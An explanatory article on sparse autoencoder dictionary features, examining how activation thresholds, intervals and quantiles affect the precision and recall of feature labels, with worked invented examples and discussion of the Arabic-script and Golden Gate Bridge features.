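# Activation thresholds and the precision of dictionary features as concept labels

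## Dictionary features, their activations and their labels

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal activity to split that activity into parts that a person can name. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation vector. Individual neurons often have no clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron of a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper proposes that the cause is superposition, meaning that a network may represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Researchers train sparse autoencoders to try to recover these combinations.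 The result is a dictionary of directions in the model's activation space, usually with many more directions than the activation vector has entries. Each unit of the dictionary is called a feature.

Because a dictionary can hold millions of features, a second language model usually describes each one from texts that activate it. This description is an explanation, and it becomes a label when someone uses it to tag documents. A label that fits the texts that activate a feature most strongly may not fit those that activate it weakly, and in a large corpus the weak cases can far outnumber the strong ones.

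### One token through the autoencoder

The autoencoder has two halves. Its encoder turns the activation vector of one token into a list of feature activations, one for each feature in the dictionary:

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

Here x is the token's activation vector, and w_i is a list of the same length containing the encoder weights of feature i. The dot product w_i · x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when x points strongly in the direction of w_i. The bias b_i is a single number added to the dot product. Training sets both the weights and the bias. ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If the bias is −2.4, a token with a dot product of 3.1 has an activation of 0.7. A token with a dot product of 1.9 gets −0.5 before the ReLU and zero after it, so the feature is off for that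 token. Bricken and colleagues subtract a fixed vector from x before they apply the weights, which is equivalent to using a different b_i.

The decoder runs in the other direction and rebuilds an approximation of the original vector:

x̂ = b_dec + f_1(x) d_1 + f_2(x) d_2 + …

Each d_i is the direction of feature i, and b_dec is a constant vector. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained their autoencoders to minimise the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the sum of all activations, each multiplied by the length of its d_i. The penalty pushes most activations to exactly zero. They worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million features, but on average fewer than 300 were active on a token. Many later autoencoders replace ReLU with other functions, some of which also set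 small positive values to zero.

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, which still uses the ReLU form of the encoder, Zhang and Wang (2026) treat the encoder's w_i as the boundary that controls when a feature is active and the decoder's d_i as the content the feature adds to the vector. They find that the two can point in quite different directions. An explanation based on activating texts describes when the feature is active, which the encoder determines.

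### The histogram and the label

Running the autoencoder over a corpus gives an activation value for each feature on each token. A feature's activation histogram shows how often each nonzero value occurs, and its activation range runs from just above zero to the maximum. A typical histogram has many weak values and a thin tail of strong ones.

Published figures on this shape are incomplete. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) reports a median non-zero activation of 518, a mean of 714 and a 95th percentile of 1,832 for an autoencoder on one layer of Google's Gemma-3-27B. A mean so far above the median indicates a long tail of strong values. But the figures pool all features, and the autoencoder outputs zero below a threshold that it learns for each feature, so the weakest values that a ReLU would let through are missing. The distributions of individual features can also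 differ from the pooled one. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports anecdotally that activation distributions often have several peaks, especially in early layers.

Activation values have no common unit. An activation above 5 is strong for one feature in Bricken and colleagues' dictionary, whereas 500 is ordinary in the Gemma layer. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) counts a feature as active in its test corpus only if its maximum activation exceeds a threshold, which is 0.1 for Pythia-160M and 100 for Apertus-8B. Features within a single dictionary may also differ in the range and distribution of their activations, as *BehaviorBox* (2025) points out. A value of 3 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the feature's range.

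To explain a feature, the researcher ranks the texts by activation and gives some of them to a language model, which generates a description of what they have in common. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* uses the 10 sentences with the highest activation. *BehaviorBox* takes the top 50 words and drops those on which the feature is barely active, using a cut-off relative to the feature's own activations. If a feature is active on 1,000 sentences, an explanation drawn from the top 10 is based on 1% of them.

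Bricken and colleagues warned in 2023 that many neurons appear to have a single meaning in their top examples but turn out to have several when weaker activations are examined. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found a related problem with features. Explanations based only on top examples were often concise and accurate for those examples but failed to capture the whole distribution. Explanations based on examples from every decile (tenth) of the activations could instead be too broad to be useful.

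### Tagging with a threshold

The simplest way to tag text with a feature is to choose a threshold t and flag every token on which the feature's activation exceeds t. With t = 0, this rule flags everything on which the feature is active. Tagging a document first requires combining its token activations into one number, such as their maximum. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) uses a rule of this kind to measure how common features are in a corpus. It sets the threshold to the median of all positive activations in the dictionary, pooled over features and examples. A single threshold for the whole dictionary is convenient, but it is strict for features with generally low activations and lax for those with generally high ones.

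In an invented example, a feature has the label "suspension bridges", and 400 of the 100,000 documents in a corpus discuss suspension bridges. The concept's base rate, the share of documents that contain it, is 0.4%. The feature is active on 1,000 documents, with activations up to 10. A flagged document is a true positive if it contains the concept and a false positive otherwise.

| Threshold t | Flagged | True positives | False positives | Missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
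|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 300 | 700 | 100 | 30% | 75% | 0.43 |
| 2 | 300 | 195 | 105 | 205 | 65% | 49% | 0.56 |
| 4 | 120 | 105 | 15 | 295 | 88% | 26% | 0.40 |
| 6 | 50 | 49 | 1 | 351 | 98% | 12% | 0.22 |
| 8 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 385 | 100% | 4% | 0.07 |

Precision is the share of flagged documents that contain the concept, which at t = 2 is 195 of 300. Recall is the share of documents containing the concept that the rule flags, which at t = 2 is 195 of 400. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it stays low unless both are reasonably high. Among these five thresholds, t = 2 has the best F1, though a user who must avoid false positives would still prefer t = 6. The feature is off on 100 of the 400 documents that contain the concept, so no threshold brings recall above 75% without flagging the entire corpus.

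The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall for every possible threshold. Raising the threshold lowers recall or leaves it unchanged. Precision usually rises as recall falls, but *Predicting and Validating Protein Interactions Using Network Structure*, which uses the same curve in biology, notes that the curve need not decrease steadily. Average precision reduces the curve to one number. It is the sum, over thresholds from strictest to loosest, of the precision at each step multiplied by the recall gained in that step. For the five thresholds above, the sum is about 0.47, though a finer series would shift it somewhat. Ranking the documents at random would score about 0.004, the base rate.

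"Specificity" has different meanings in Anthropic's papers and in medical statistics, which can cause serious misreadings. In Anthropic's papers it means precision. Bricken and colleagues call a feature specific if the context is usually present when the feature is on, and Templeton and colleagues use the word in the same sense. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* defines specificity as the proportion of actual negatives that a test correctly calls negative. In medical statistics, precision is called positive predictive value. "Sensitivity" means recall in both fields.

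When a concept is rare, the two meanings of specificity give very different numbers. Of the 99,600 documents that do not discuss suspension bridges, the rule with t = 0 wrongly flags 700, so its specificity in the medical sense is 99.3%, but its precision is 30%. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) show that this difference leads people to misjudge classifiers when negatives greatly outnumber positives, and they recommend precision-recall plots for such data.

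Precision also depends on how common the concept is in the corpus. If documents about suspension bridges were ten times as common, and the feature still flagged 75% of them and 0.7% of the rest, precision at t = 0 would rise from 30% to about 82%.

### Intervals and quantiles

A threshold lumps together everything above it. To see how the label fares at different strengths, researchers cut the activation range into bands and examine each one. Activation intervals are bands of equal width. Bricken and colleagues, for example, divided the range of each feature into 11 intervals between zero and its maximum. Activation quantiles instead hold equal numbers of examples, as the deciles of Paulo and colleagues do. The choice matters a good deal for a lopsided histogram. Here is the invented feature again, with its 1,000 active documents in five bands of either kind:

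| Band | Interval | Documents in interval | Share with concept | Documents in quantile | Share with concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 0–2 | 700 | 15% | 200 | 5% |
| Second | 2–4 | 180 | 50% | 200 | 10% |
| Third | 4–6 | 70 | 80% | 200 | 20% |
| Fourth | 6–8 | 35 | 97% | 200 | 40% |
| Strongest | 8–10 | 15 | 100% | 200 | 75% |

The label holds for at least half the documents in four of the five intervals, but in only one of the quantiles. A reader who samples the same number of documents from each interval will find the concept in about 68% of them. Sampling equally from each quantile gives 30%, which is the precision at t = 0. The interval figure is higher because the two strongest intervals make up two fifths of the sample, though together they contain only 50 documents.

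Intervals and quantiles are both valid ways to group documents by activation. Intervals show how reliable the label is at a given activation strength, while quantiles show what a typical active document is like. A single interval covers all activations below 2, so it hides any differences among the three weakest quantiles, which all fall in that range. The strongest quantile mixes documents at 3 with documents at 10, so it hides how reliable the label is at the highest activations.

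Another weakness of intervals is that their edges depend on the maximum activation, a problem Zhang and Wang raise with scoring methods that use intervals. If the strongest document in the example had an activation of 20 instead of 10, each interval would be twice as wide and the lowest would contain 880 of the 1,000 documents, but the quantiles would not change. Zhang and Wang therefore sort each feature's examples into low, medium and high groups by quantile.

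Both sets of bands are based on a single curve, the probability that the concept is present at each exact activation value a. Precision at a threshold is the average of this curve over all activations above the threshold, weighted by how often each value occurs. This average can overstate how often the concept is present in items just above the threshold. At t = 2, the invented feature has a precision of 65%, although only half of the documents with activations between 2 and 4 contain the concept.

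The probability that a concept is present can rise steeply with a feature's activation. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script, which they chose partly because a computer can easily check which script a token belongs to. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The share was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% above an activation of 5. A tag based only on the weakest activations would have been wrong about three times in four, even though Arabic script was about 190 times as common there as in the training data overall. For any feature, label and corpus, we therefore need to find out how P(concept present | activation = a) changes with a.

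## What strong and weak activations of one feature respond to

To measure how P(concept present | activation = a) changes with a, researchers need a way to decide whether each token contains the concept. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used a formula based on the characters in the text, which works for only a few concepts. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, had a language model rate the text. This works for many more concepts but relies on the model's judgement. In both studies, strong activations fit the label much better than weak ones. Readers of the second study disagreed about how much the weak activations matter.

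### A test for Arabic script

The Arabic-script feature comes from a dictionary of 4,096 features for a small language model with a single layer. To check it, Bricken and colleagues gave each token a score:

score(s) = log [ P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) ]

Here s is a short string that ends with the token. P(s | Arabic script) is the probability of the string in Arabic-script text, and P(s) is its probability in the training data as a whole. A positive score means the string is more likely in Arabic-script text than in the data overall. Earlier tokens can influence an activation, so the token's score is the highest among strings of different lengths.

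They estimated P(s | Arabic) with Bayes' rule, as P(Arabic | s) × P(s) / P(Arabic). In the score, P(s) cancels, which leaves log [ P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic) ]. They set P(Arabic | s) to 1 if every character in s belongs to the blocks that the Unicode standard reserves for Arabic script, and to 10⁻¹⁰ if any character does not. Since Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, the score is about 6.6 in the first case and −16.4 in the second. The score therefore works almost like a yes-or-no test, except for tokens that contain only part of a character, which are common in non-Latin scripts. For these tokens, they sampled occurrences and used the fraction that came from Arabic script.

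This test counts punctuation and other characters shared with other scripts as non-Arabic, even in the middle of an Arabic sentence, so some of the apparent false positives may come from Arabic text.

### The odds behind a weak activation

The study's percentages are easier to compare as odds. If a share p of tokens are in Arabic script, the odds are p / (1 − p). Bayes' rule then becomes a multiplication:

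odds after seeing the activation = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much more often Arabic tokens produce activations of that strength than other tokens do. Dividing the odds in each group of tokens by the odds in the whole training set gives the ratio for that group:

| Tokens | Share in Arabic script | Odds | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training tokens | 0.13% | 1 to 768 | 1 |
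| Feature barely active | 25% | 1 to 3 | about 256 |
| Feature active at any strength | 81% | 4.3 to 1 | about 3,300 |
| Activation above 5 | 98% | 49 to 1 | about 37,600 |

The last ratio is very sensitive to rounding in the 98% share. It would be about 30,000 if the true share were 97.5% and about 50,000 if it were 98.5%.

Even a very weak activation multiplies the odds that a token is in Arabic script by about 256, which is strong evidence but not enough for a good label. Arabic script is so rare that the odds would have to be multiplied by 768 for half of the flagged tokens to be in Arabic script, and by about 6,900 for nine in ten.

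The same evidence would make a good label in a corpus where Arabic script is more common. Suppose 5% of the tokens in a newspaper archive are in Arabic script, so the starting odds are 1 to 19. If the likelihood ratio is still 256, a barely active feature raises the odds to about 13 to 1, and 93% of the tokens it flags are in Arabic script. The ratio might change, though, because an archive with a lot of Hebrew or Persian, for example, would contain a different mix of likely errors and correct matches than the original training data.

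### Other features that a formula can check

Bricken and colleagues ran similar tests on features for DNA sequences, Hebrew script and base64, a way to write binary data as ordinary characters. They chose all four features because these were easy to analyse, so we cannot infer how a typical feature behaves from the results.

For DNA, the formula looks for strings made up only of the letters A, T, C and G. All ten random examples with an activation above 6 were DNA sequences. At weaker activations, the formula often gave a negative result, which would normally suggest that the label did not fit. On manual inspection, however, the feature had correctly indicated DNA in all but two of the random examples where it disagreed with the formula. Much of the apparent loss of precision therefore came from the formula, which missed, for instance, DNA sequences with spaces between groups of letters.

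Some of the Hebrew feature's weak activations were real false positives, mostly on text in other non-Latin scripts. The test also counted some strong activations as errors, but many of these were on spaces and punctuation. A similar histogram can therefore mean either that the feature is imprecise or that the test is too narrow, and one has to read the examples to find out which.

Features with the same label can also differ in how precise their weak activations are. Bricken and colleagues trained a second copy of the one-layer model from a different random starting point, then trained a new dictionary on it. The new dictionary's closest match to the Arabic-script feature had a correlation of 0.91 with the original across about 41 million tokens, and it was more precise for activations between 0 and 1. The 25% figure therefore applies to one feature in one dictionary, and it could be higher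 or lower for another Arabic-script feature.

### Weighting the histogram by activation

A histogram gives a token with an activation of 0.1 the same weight as a token with an activation of 10. Bricken and colleagues also used an expected value plot, which weights each token by its activation. If p(a) is the share of tokens with activation a, the height of the plot at a is a × p(a). The total area under the plot is the feature's mean activation, and the plot shows how much of that mean comes from text that contains the concept.

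The invented "suspension bridges" feature from the previous section shows how much the weighting can change the picture. The table below treats every activation as if it were at the midpoint of its interval:

| Interval | Documents | Share of documents | Total activation | Share of total activation | Activation from documents with the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 700 | 70% | 700 | 36% | 105 |
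| 2–4 | 180 | 18% | 540 | 27% | 270 |
| 4–6 | 70 | 7% | 350 | 18% | 280 |
| 6–8 | 35 | 3.5% | 245 | 12% | 238 |
| 8–10 | 15 | 1.5% | 135 | 7% | 135 |
| All | 1,000 | 100% | 1,970 | 100% | 1,028 |

Only 30% of the active documents discuss suspension bridges, but these documents account for 52% of the total activation.

The plot originally comes from *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of neurons in an image classifier called InceptionV1. Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand to check whether one neuron detected curves. The neuron was active in about 11% of cases, usually very weakly. Its strong activations were reliably on curves, but they were too rare to see on an ordinary plot of the distribution. In the distribution weighted by activation, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. *Curve Detectors* argues that this weighting gives a rough estimate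 of how much each part of the activation range influences the rest of the network.

The same study used an expected value plot instead of a precision-recall curve because the neuron appeared to be weakly active or off on most of the images classed as curves. Recall would have depended mostly on those images, where labelling errors were a serious concern. Many images that Cammarata had not counted as curves turned out to contain subtle ones. The expected value plot avoids this problem by giving little weight to weak activations and none to cases where the neuron is off, but a user who wants to find every curve has to account for both.

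Most of the Arabic-script feature's total activation comes from Arabic text, as we would expect from the shares in the odds table.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

A formula cannot easily detect a subject such as neuroscience or public transport. For their study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues therefore gave another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, a label and a passage with the active tokens highlighted. They asked it to rate how well the two matched on a scale from 0 to 3:

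| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The label has nothing to do with any part of the passage, compared with ordinary internet text. |
| 1 | The passage is related to the label, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted text. |
| 2 | The highlighted text is loosely related to the label, or the text around it is related. |
| 3 | The label clearly describes the highlighted text. |

Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations for each of four features: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. The authors checked some of the ratings by hand. They again chose features with straightforward meanings, but also rated a random sample separately. The paper dates from May 2024, before the models now in use, but its authors posted it on arXiv only in May 2026.

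The strongest activations of the four features all matched their labels well, and the ratings fell as the activations became weaker. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was most active on text that mentioned the bridge. Its weaker activations also included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions, some in San Francisco. The transit feature was strongly active on trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. One of its weak activations was on mechanical instructions explaining which holes to use for particular parts. The instructions are somewhat related to passing through something, but a user searching for documents about public transport would not want them.

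These ratings are less definite than a check for Arabic script. A passage about Alcatraz might score 1 or 2 for the label "Golden Gate Bridge" because it concerns another landmark in the same city. It is a false positive for a user who wants documents about the bridge, but it would be a true positive if the label were "San Francisco landmarks". The precision of a tag therefore depends on the wording of the label and on the lowest score that counts as a match. Precision at weak activations will be lower if only a 3 counts than if a 2 is enough.

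### The median activation

Within two weeks, two readers had posted criticisms of these results on LessWrong, a forum where many AI researchers discuss their work. AIZI (2024), in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, pointed out that the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" describes only the strongest activations. Among texts where the feature is active, Claude 3 Opus rated a median example as irrelevant to the bridge. AIZI estimated by eye that the activations fell into a large weak group and a small strong group, with at least 90% of them, and possibly 99%, in the weak group.

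These percentages are approximate readings of a published graph, so they only roughly indicate how low the feature's precision might be. If every activation in the strong group is about the bridge and none in the weak group is, a tag with a threshold of zero has a precision between 1% and 10%. A threshold between the two groups would then remove all the false positives and keep all the true positives.

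If even a small share of the weak activations are correct matches, a threshold that excludes them can miss a large share of all correct matches. Suppose the feature is active on 1,000 tokens, 100 strongly and 900 weakly, and all the strong activations are about the bridge. If 5% of the weak activations are also about the bridge, they add 45 correct matches to the 100 strong ones. Precision is then 14.5% at a threshold of zero. A threshold between the groups raises it to 100% but misses 45 of the 145 correct matches, or almost a third. To detect this loss, the ratings in the weak group would have to be quite accurate, because they must distinguish 5% from zero.

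AIZI also objected that Anthropic's paper showed examples from activation intervals instead of deciles, and suggested stating the share of activations in each interval next to its examples. The paper's experiments on behaviour also concentrated on strong activations. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the feature at ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This result supports the label at very high activations but does not show what the feature does at a tenth of its maximum.

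The objection applies to some features more than others. For the Arabic-script feature, 81% of active tokens were in Arabic script. If that share rises steadily with activation, a token at the median activation must be more likely than not to be in Arabic script. Otherwise, fewer than half of the tokens below the median would be in Arabic script, and the overall share would be less than 75% even if every token above the median were.

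Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, reached a similar conclusion from the ratings. He called the features "leaky" because they were sometimes active on irrelevant text and sometimes surprisingly weak on relevant text. He thought the labels could be trusted only above an activation of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, and noted that few activations were that strong. He also pointed out that a passage needs little connection to the label to score 1, so a low threshold would let in a lot of marginal text.

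Burget estimated this range by eye for the features in those plots, and it does not apply to other dictionaries. His second complaint is harder to address than the first, because raising the threshold would exclude even more of the relevant text that activates the feature only weakly.

### Influence on the model

Templeton and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They were not very concerned about low ratings for the weakest activations because they did not expect those activations to be especially meaningful. They argued that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. They had also observed that rounding small activations down to zero could improve precision for weak activations without increasing the autoencoder's reconstruction error much.

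The argument about influence is clearest in a one-layer model. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities. In Bricken and colleagues' model, the contribution of feature i to the logits is approximately

f_i(x) × v_i

where v_i is a fixed list with one number for each possible next token. If the entry for an Arabic character is 0.2, an activation of 1 raises its logit by 0.2 and an activation of 10 raises it by 2. The relationship is only approximate because the model also rescales its internal values before it produces the logits.

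Bricken and colleagues tested the Arabic-script feature's effect by setting it to zero and measuring how the model's predictions changed. Predictions of Arabic text became worse, and the change was larger where the feature had been more active. However, they compared two groups of examples, and the weaker group still had about half the activation of the stronger one, so the comparison leaves out the weakest activations.

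In a model with many layers, the output need not grow in proportion to the activation, because later layers can respond nonlinearly. For example, a later unit might switch on when the feature reaches 2 and remain unchanged as it rises to 10, so most of the effect would come from the first small increase. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged having no conclusive argument for deep models. They relied partly on the many approximately linear paths through such models. They also noted that the effect must become small when the activation is close enough to zero, but this does not establish how close it must be.

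Activation is also a poor guide to influence when we compare different features. Burget quotes a result from Templeton and colleagues in which only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal had the largest effect on the output. A weakly active feature can therefore affect the output more than a strongly active one, even if any single feature has more effect when it is more active.

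Weak activations may also contribute to computations in ways their label does not describe. Suppose a later feature adds the Golden Gate Bridge feature to a feature for positive sentiment. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" may adequately explain the bridge feature's contribution when the feature is strongly active, but not when it is weakly active. The weak activation still affects the later feature, so an explanation of the model's output would have a gap.

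The number of weak activations matters too. If 90% of a feature's activations are weak, and on average a tenth as strong as the rest, they provide 47% of the total activation. Under the linear argument, each weak activation has little effect, but together they have almost as much as the strong ones. The observation about rounding is better evidence that the very weakest activations can be ignored, at least for reconstruction, but Templeton and colleagues gave no figures for it. In a comment on Burget's post, Joseph Bloom called for a thorough study of the effects of removing low activations from a trained autoencoder.

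### What matters for tagging

These arguments about influence have little bearing on whether a tag is correct. Whether a document mentions the Golden Gate Bridge does not depend on how much the feature changes Claude's next token. If a tag with a threshold of zero is wrong for nine documents in ten, it does not help the user that those nine activations had little effect on the model. AIZI's objection and the likelihood ratios for Arabic script are therefore directly relevant to tagging.

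AIZI gives the example of a safety system that shuts down an AI whenever its "code error" feature is active. The feature is also active on text without code errors, so the system would shut down the AI too often. A higher threshold would reduce these false alarms, but the system could then miss some real errors. To choose a threshold, the operator needs to know how often each kind of mistake occurs at each one. An expected value plot doesn't show this because it weights activations by their size, while a false alarm causes one shutdown whether the activation was 1 or 10.

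The plot does matter if the user adds up activations instead of counting documents. For example, a researcher might use a feature's total activation to compare how much two newspapers write about bridges. In the invented case above, 52% of that total would come from documents about suspension bridges, compared with 30% of a simple count. Weighting by activation would make the comparison less noisy, but almost half of the total would still come from documents about something else.

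AIZI's estimate of the median describes individual activations, so it may not apply to a tagger that uses the maximum activation across a whole document. A document about the Golden Gate Bridge is likely to mention it several times, so its maximum will often be stronger than a typical single activation. Longer documents also have more chances for error. If a feature is wrongly active on one token in 10,000, and these errors are independent, a document of 1,000 tokens has about a 10% chance of getting the wrong tag when the threshold is zero.

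## Why weak activations depart from the label

For the Arabic-script feature, Bricken and colleagues suggested three reasons why weak activations fit the label less well than strong ones. Their formula may misclassify some text, the language model may be uncertain about which script it is processing, or the autoencoder may fail to separate the feature from others. Templeton and colleagues also suggested model uncertainty and an imperfect autoencoder for their features from Claude 3 Sonnet. They added that a feature may respond weakly to subjects related to its main one, that the directions of different features may interfere, and that the label may be slightly wrong.

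Both papers present these causes only as possibilities, but which one applies matters a great deal when choosing a threshold, because a threshold removes almost only errors if the weak activations are noise but removes true positives if they are peripheral examples of the concept. A single feature can also have several of these problems at once.

### Activation as confidence

A feature's activation might measure how strongly the text so far points to the concept. Language models process text from left to right, so the evidence at a given token is often incomplete. The model that Bricken and colleagues studied might fail to recognise a script because it had only one layer and often had to work with fragments of characters. If activation measures confidence, some weak activations will occur where the concept is absent, just as some days stay dry when the forecast gives a 25% chance of rain.

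In that case, a threshold sets a minimum probability that the concept is present. Raising the threshold removes correct activations along with wrong ones, because the feature's activation contains nothing else that distinguishes them. But later tokens may make clear whether the concept is present, so a tag based on a document's maximum activation could be more accurate than one based on a single token.

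A researcher could test this explanation by varying the evidence while keeping the subject fixed. A passage about the Golden Gate Bridge might describe the towers, the fog and the traffic before it gives the name. If activation measures confidence, it should be weak at first and strong once the name appears. A passage that is clearly about Alcatraz should not activate the feature at all.

### Central and peripheral examples

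Templeton and colleagues also suggest that a feature may activate strongly on central examples of a concept and weakly on related ideas. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature activates weakly on other landmarks. They often found that weak activations were still somewhat related to the label or to a more general version of it.

If this is the cause, the Alcatraz passage should activate the feature weakly no matter how clear it is. Activation should also fall in a consistent order, perhaps from the Golden Gate Bridge to other nearby bridges and then to monuments in other countries. The threshold would then determine how broad the concept is.

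### Interference between directions

A space with 4,096 dimensions can have at most 4,096 directions that are all at right angles to each other. A dictionary with more features than that must use directions that overlap slightly. When the encoder takes the dot product of a token's activation vector with one feature's weights, it also picks up a little of the other features present.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a concept adds 10 units of its direction d to the activation vector whenever it is present. On every token, 100 other features each add 10 units in a random direction. The encoder uses d as its weights and has a bias of −5, so its result before the ReLU, called the pre-activation, is

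z = s + 10 (d · d_1 + d · d_2 + … + d · d_100) − 5

Here s is 10 if the concept is present and 0 if it is not. The dot product of two random directions in 4,096 dimensions averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or 1/64. The noise from 100 features therefore has a standard deviation of

10 × √100 / 64 ≈ 1.56

Without the concept, the feature is active only if the noise exceeds 5, which is 3.2 standard deviations. For normally distributed noise, this happens on about 0.07% of tokens. That is a very low rate of error, but suppose the concept itself occurs on only 0.01% of tokens. In 10 million tokens, the feature then behaves as follows:

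| Threshold | True positives | False positives | Precision | Recall | Chance of the concept exactly at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 6,870 | 13% | 99.9% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 995 | 615 | 62% | 99.5% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 973 | 37 | 96% | 97.3% | 27% |
| 3 | 900 | 2 | 99.8% | 90.0% | 96% |

A threshold of 2 raises precision from 13% to 96% and lowers recall by less than 3 points. If interference is the main cause of weak activations, a modest threshold solves most of the problem.

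The last column comes from the likelihood ratio at activation a, which in this model is exp(10a / 1.56²). Each extra unit of activation multiplies the odds that the concept is present by about 60. The feature therefore looks like a measure of confidence even though the model has no uncertainty in this example, so we cannot use the rise in probability with activation to decide which of the two explanations is right.

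The result is sensitive to the amount of noise. With 200 other active features instead of 100, the standard deviation rises to 2.21, and precision at a threshold of zero falls below 1%. Raising the threshold to 2 increases precision to only about 11%.

Real dictionaries differ from this example in two ways. Training can adjust the encoder's weights to avoid the most common sources of interference, which should reduce the noise. Real directions are also not random. Templeton and colleagues consistently found that features with nearby directions had related meanings, so interference may fall mostly on related text rather than evenly on all text.

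*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes a feature, found in autoencoders trained on the small language model GPT-2, that is active on about 30% of tokens. Its activation on the first token of a text is almost always close to 14.7. Most of its activations on later tokens are much weaker and have no apparent meaning. The paper conjectures that these weak activations are interference with the direction for the first position. For a label such as "first token of the text", a threshold of 10 would presumably remove most of the errors.

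A researcher can check for interference directly, because the dictionary contains the directions of the other features. The reconstruction x̂ splits the dot product into one part for each feature:

w_i · x̂ = w_i · b_dec + f_1 (w_i · d_1) + f_2 (w_i · d_2) + …

Feature i is active when its dot product with x exceeds −b_i. If the constant and the other features' terms add up to more than −b_i, they are enough to activate feature i without its own term. This check is only as accurate as the dictionary's reconstruction of x, because the sum leaves out whatever the reconstruction misses.

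### The same threshold on a graded concept

The threshold of 2 worked well because every real example had the same strength. Now suppose the 10 million tokens also include 1,000 peripheral examples, which add 6 units of the direction instead of 10. Their average pre-activation is 1, so the feature is active on 739 of them at a threshold of zero but only 261 at a threshold of 2.

If clear and peripheral examples of the concept both count, the threshold raises precision from 20% to 97% but lowers recall from 87% to 62%. Almost all of the lost tokens are peripheral examples, so a user who checked recall only on clear examples would not notice the loss.

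Interference from a similar feature can produce the same activations. Suppose 1,000 tokens contain a different concept with a strength of 10, and its direction has a dot product of 0.6 with d, so it also adds 6 units to the pre-activation. The feature is again active on 739 of the tokens at a threshold of zero and on 261 at a threshold of 2. But if the label is "Golden Gate Bridge" and the other concept is the Bay Bridge, all of these activations are errors. The activation alone is not enough to tell whether the model represents the Bay Bridge as a distant example of the same concept or as a separate concept with a similar direction.

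Training a second language model from a different random starting point could help identify accidental overlaps. These overlaps depend on how one model has arranged its directions, so the false positives should fall on different text in the second model. Peripheral examples should activate the matching feature weakly in both models. Bricken and colleagues noted that their two Arabic-script features agreed especially well in the main group of Arabic activations, as we would expect if some of the weaker activations were accidental. But correlations are usually lower within a narrow range of values anyway. The test also fails for overlaps that are not accidental, because both models may give similar directions to two different bridges.

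### A dictionary that separates features imperfectly

The autoencoder may mix concepts that the model represents separately. Bricken and colleagues point out that a dictionary may have fewer features than the model uses. The autoencoder still has to reconstruct the activation vectors, so the missing features may appear as weak activations spread across many of the dictionary's features.

This is still possible with a large dictionary. In the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained, roughly 65% of the 34 million features were not active on any of 10 million sample tokens.

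*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that the most frequently active features for GPT-2 often included pairs with almost exactly opposite directions. The less active feature in each pair never seemed to have a clear meaning. The paper conjectures that it exists to cancel false activations of the other, which would be a failure of training. A threshold on the more active feature would remove many of those false activations, but the less active one would still have no usable label.

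A threshold helps with a feature missing from the dictionary when that feature's activity spreads thinly over many others, because a low threshold removes it from each of them. If the missing feature's direction is very close to that of one existing feature, the existing feature may be strongly active on both concepts, and no reasonable threshold will separate them.

A researcher could test for missing features by training a larger dictionary on the same layer of the same model. If the unrelated weak activations move to new features, the smaller dictionary probably lacked features for them. Activations that reflect the model's uncertainty should remain on the original feature. The result needs careful checking because a larger dictionary may also split one concept among several features, or a more specific feature may take over some examples of a general one (feature absorption).

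Even when the dictionary is adequate, the encoder can produce weak activations that don't fit the label, because it computes each feature's activation separately. Slower methods search for the combination of features that best reconstructs the whole vector. If a weak activation disappears under such a method with the same dictionary, the simple encoder probably caused it. Bricken and colleagues avoided these methods, partly because they worried that a powerful one could recover features that the language model cannot access. Its activations might then fit the label better but describe the model's computation less accurately.

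### A label that was wrong from the start

The feature may also respond consistently to one thing while the label describes something slightly different. Templeton and colleagues think this mismatch could show up more clearly at weak activations. A label based on the strongest examples may include details that those examples share only by chance, or leave out a broader pattern. Raising the threshold then hides the error by keeping only text that resembles those examples. A better label would improve precision without discarding any activations.

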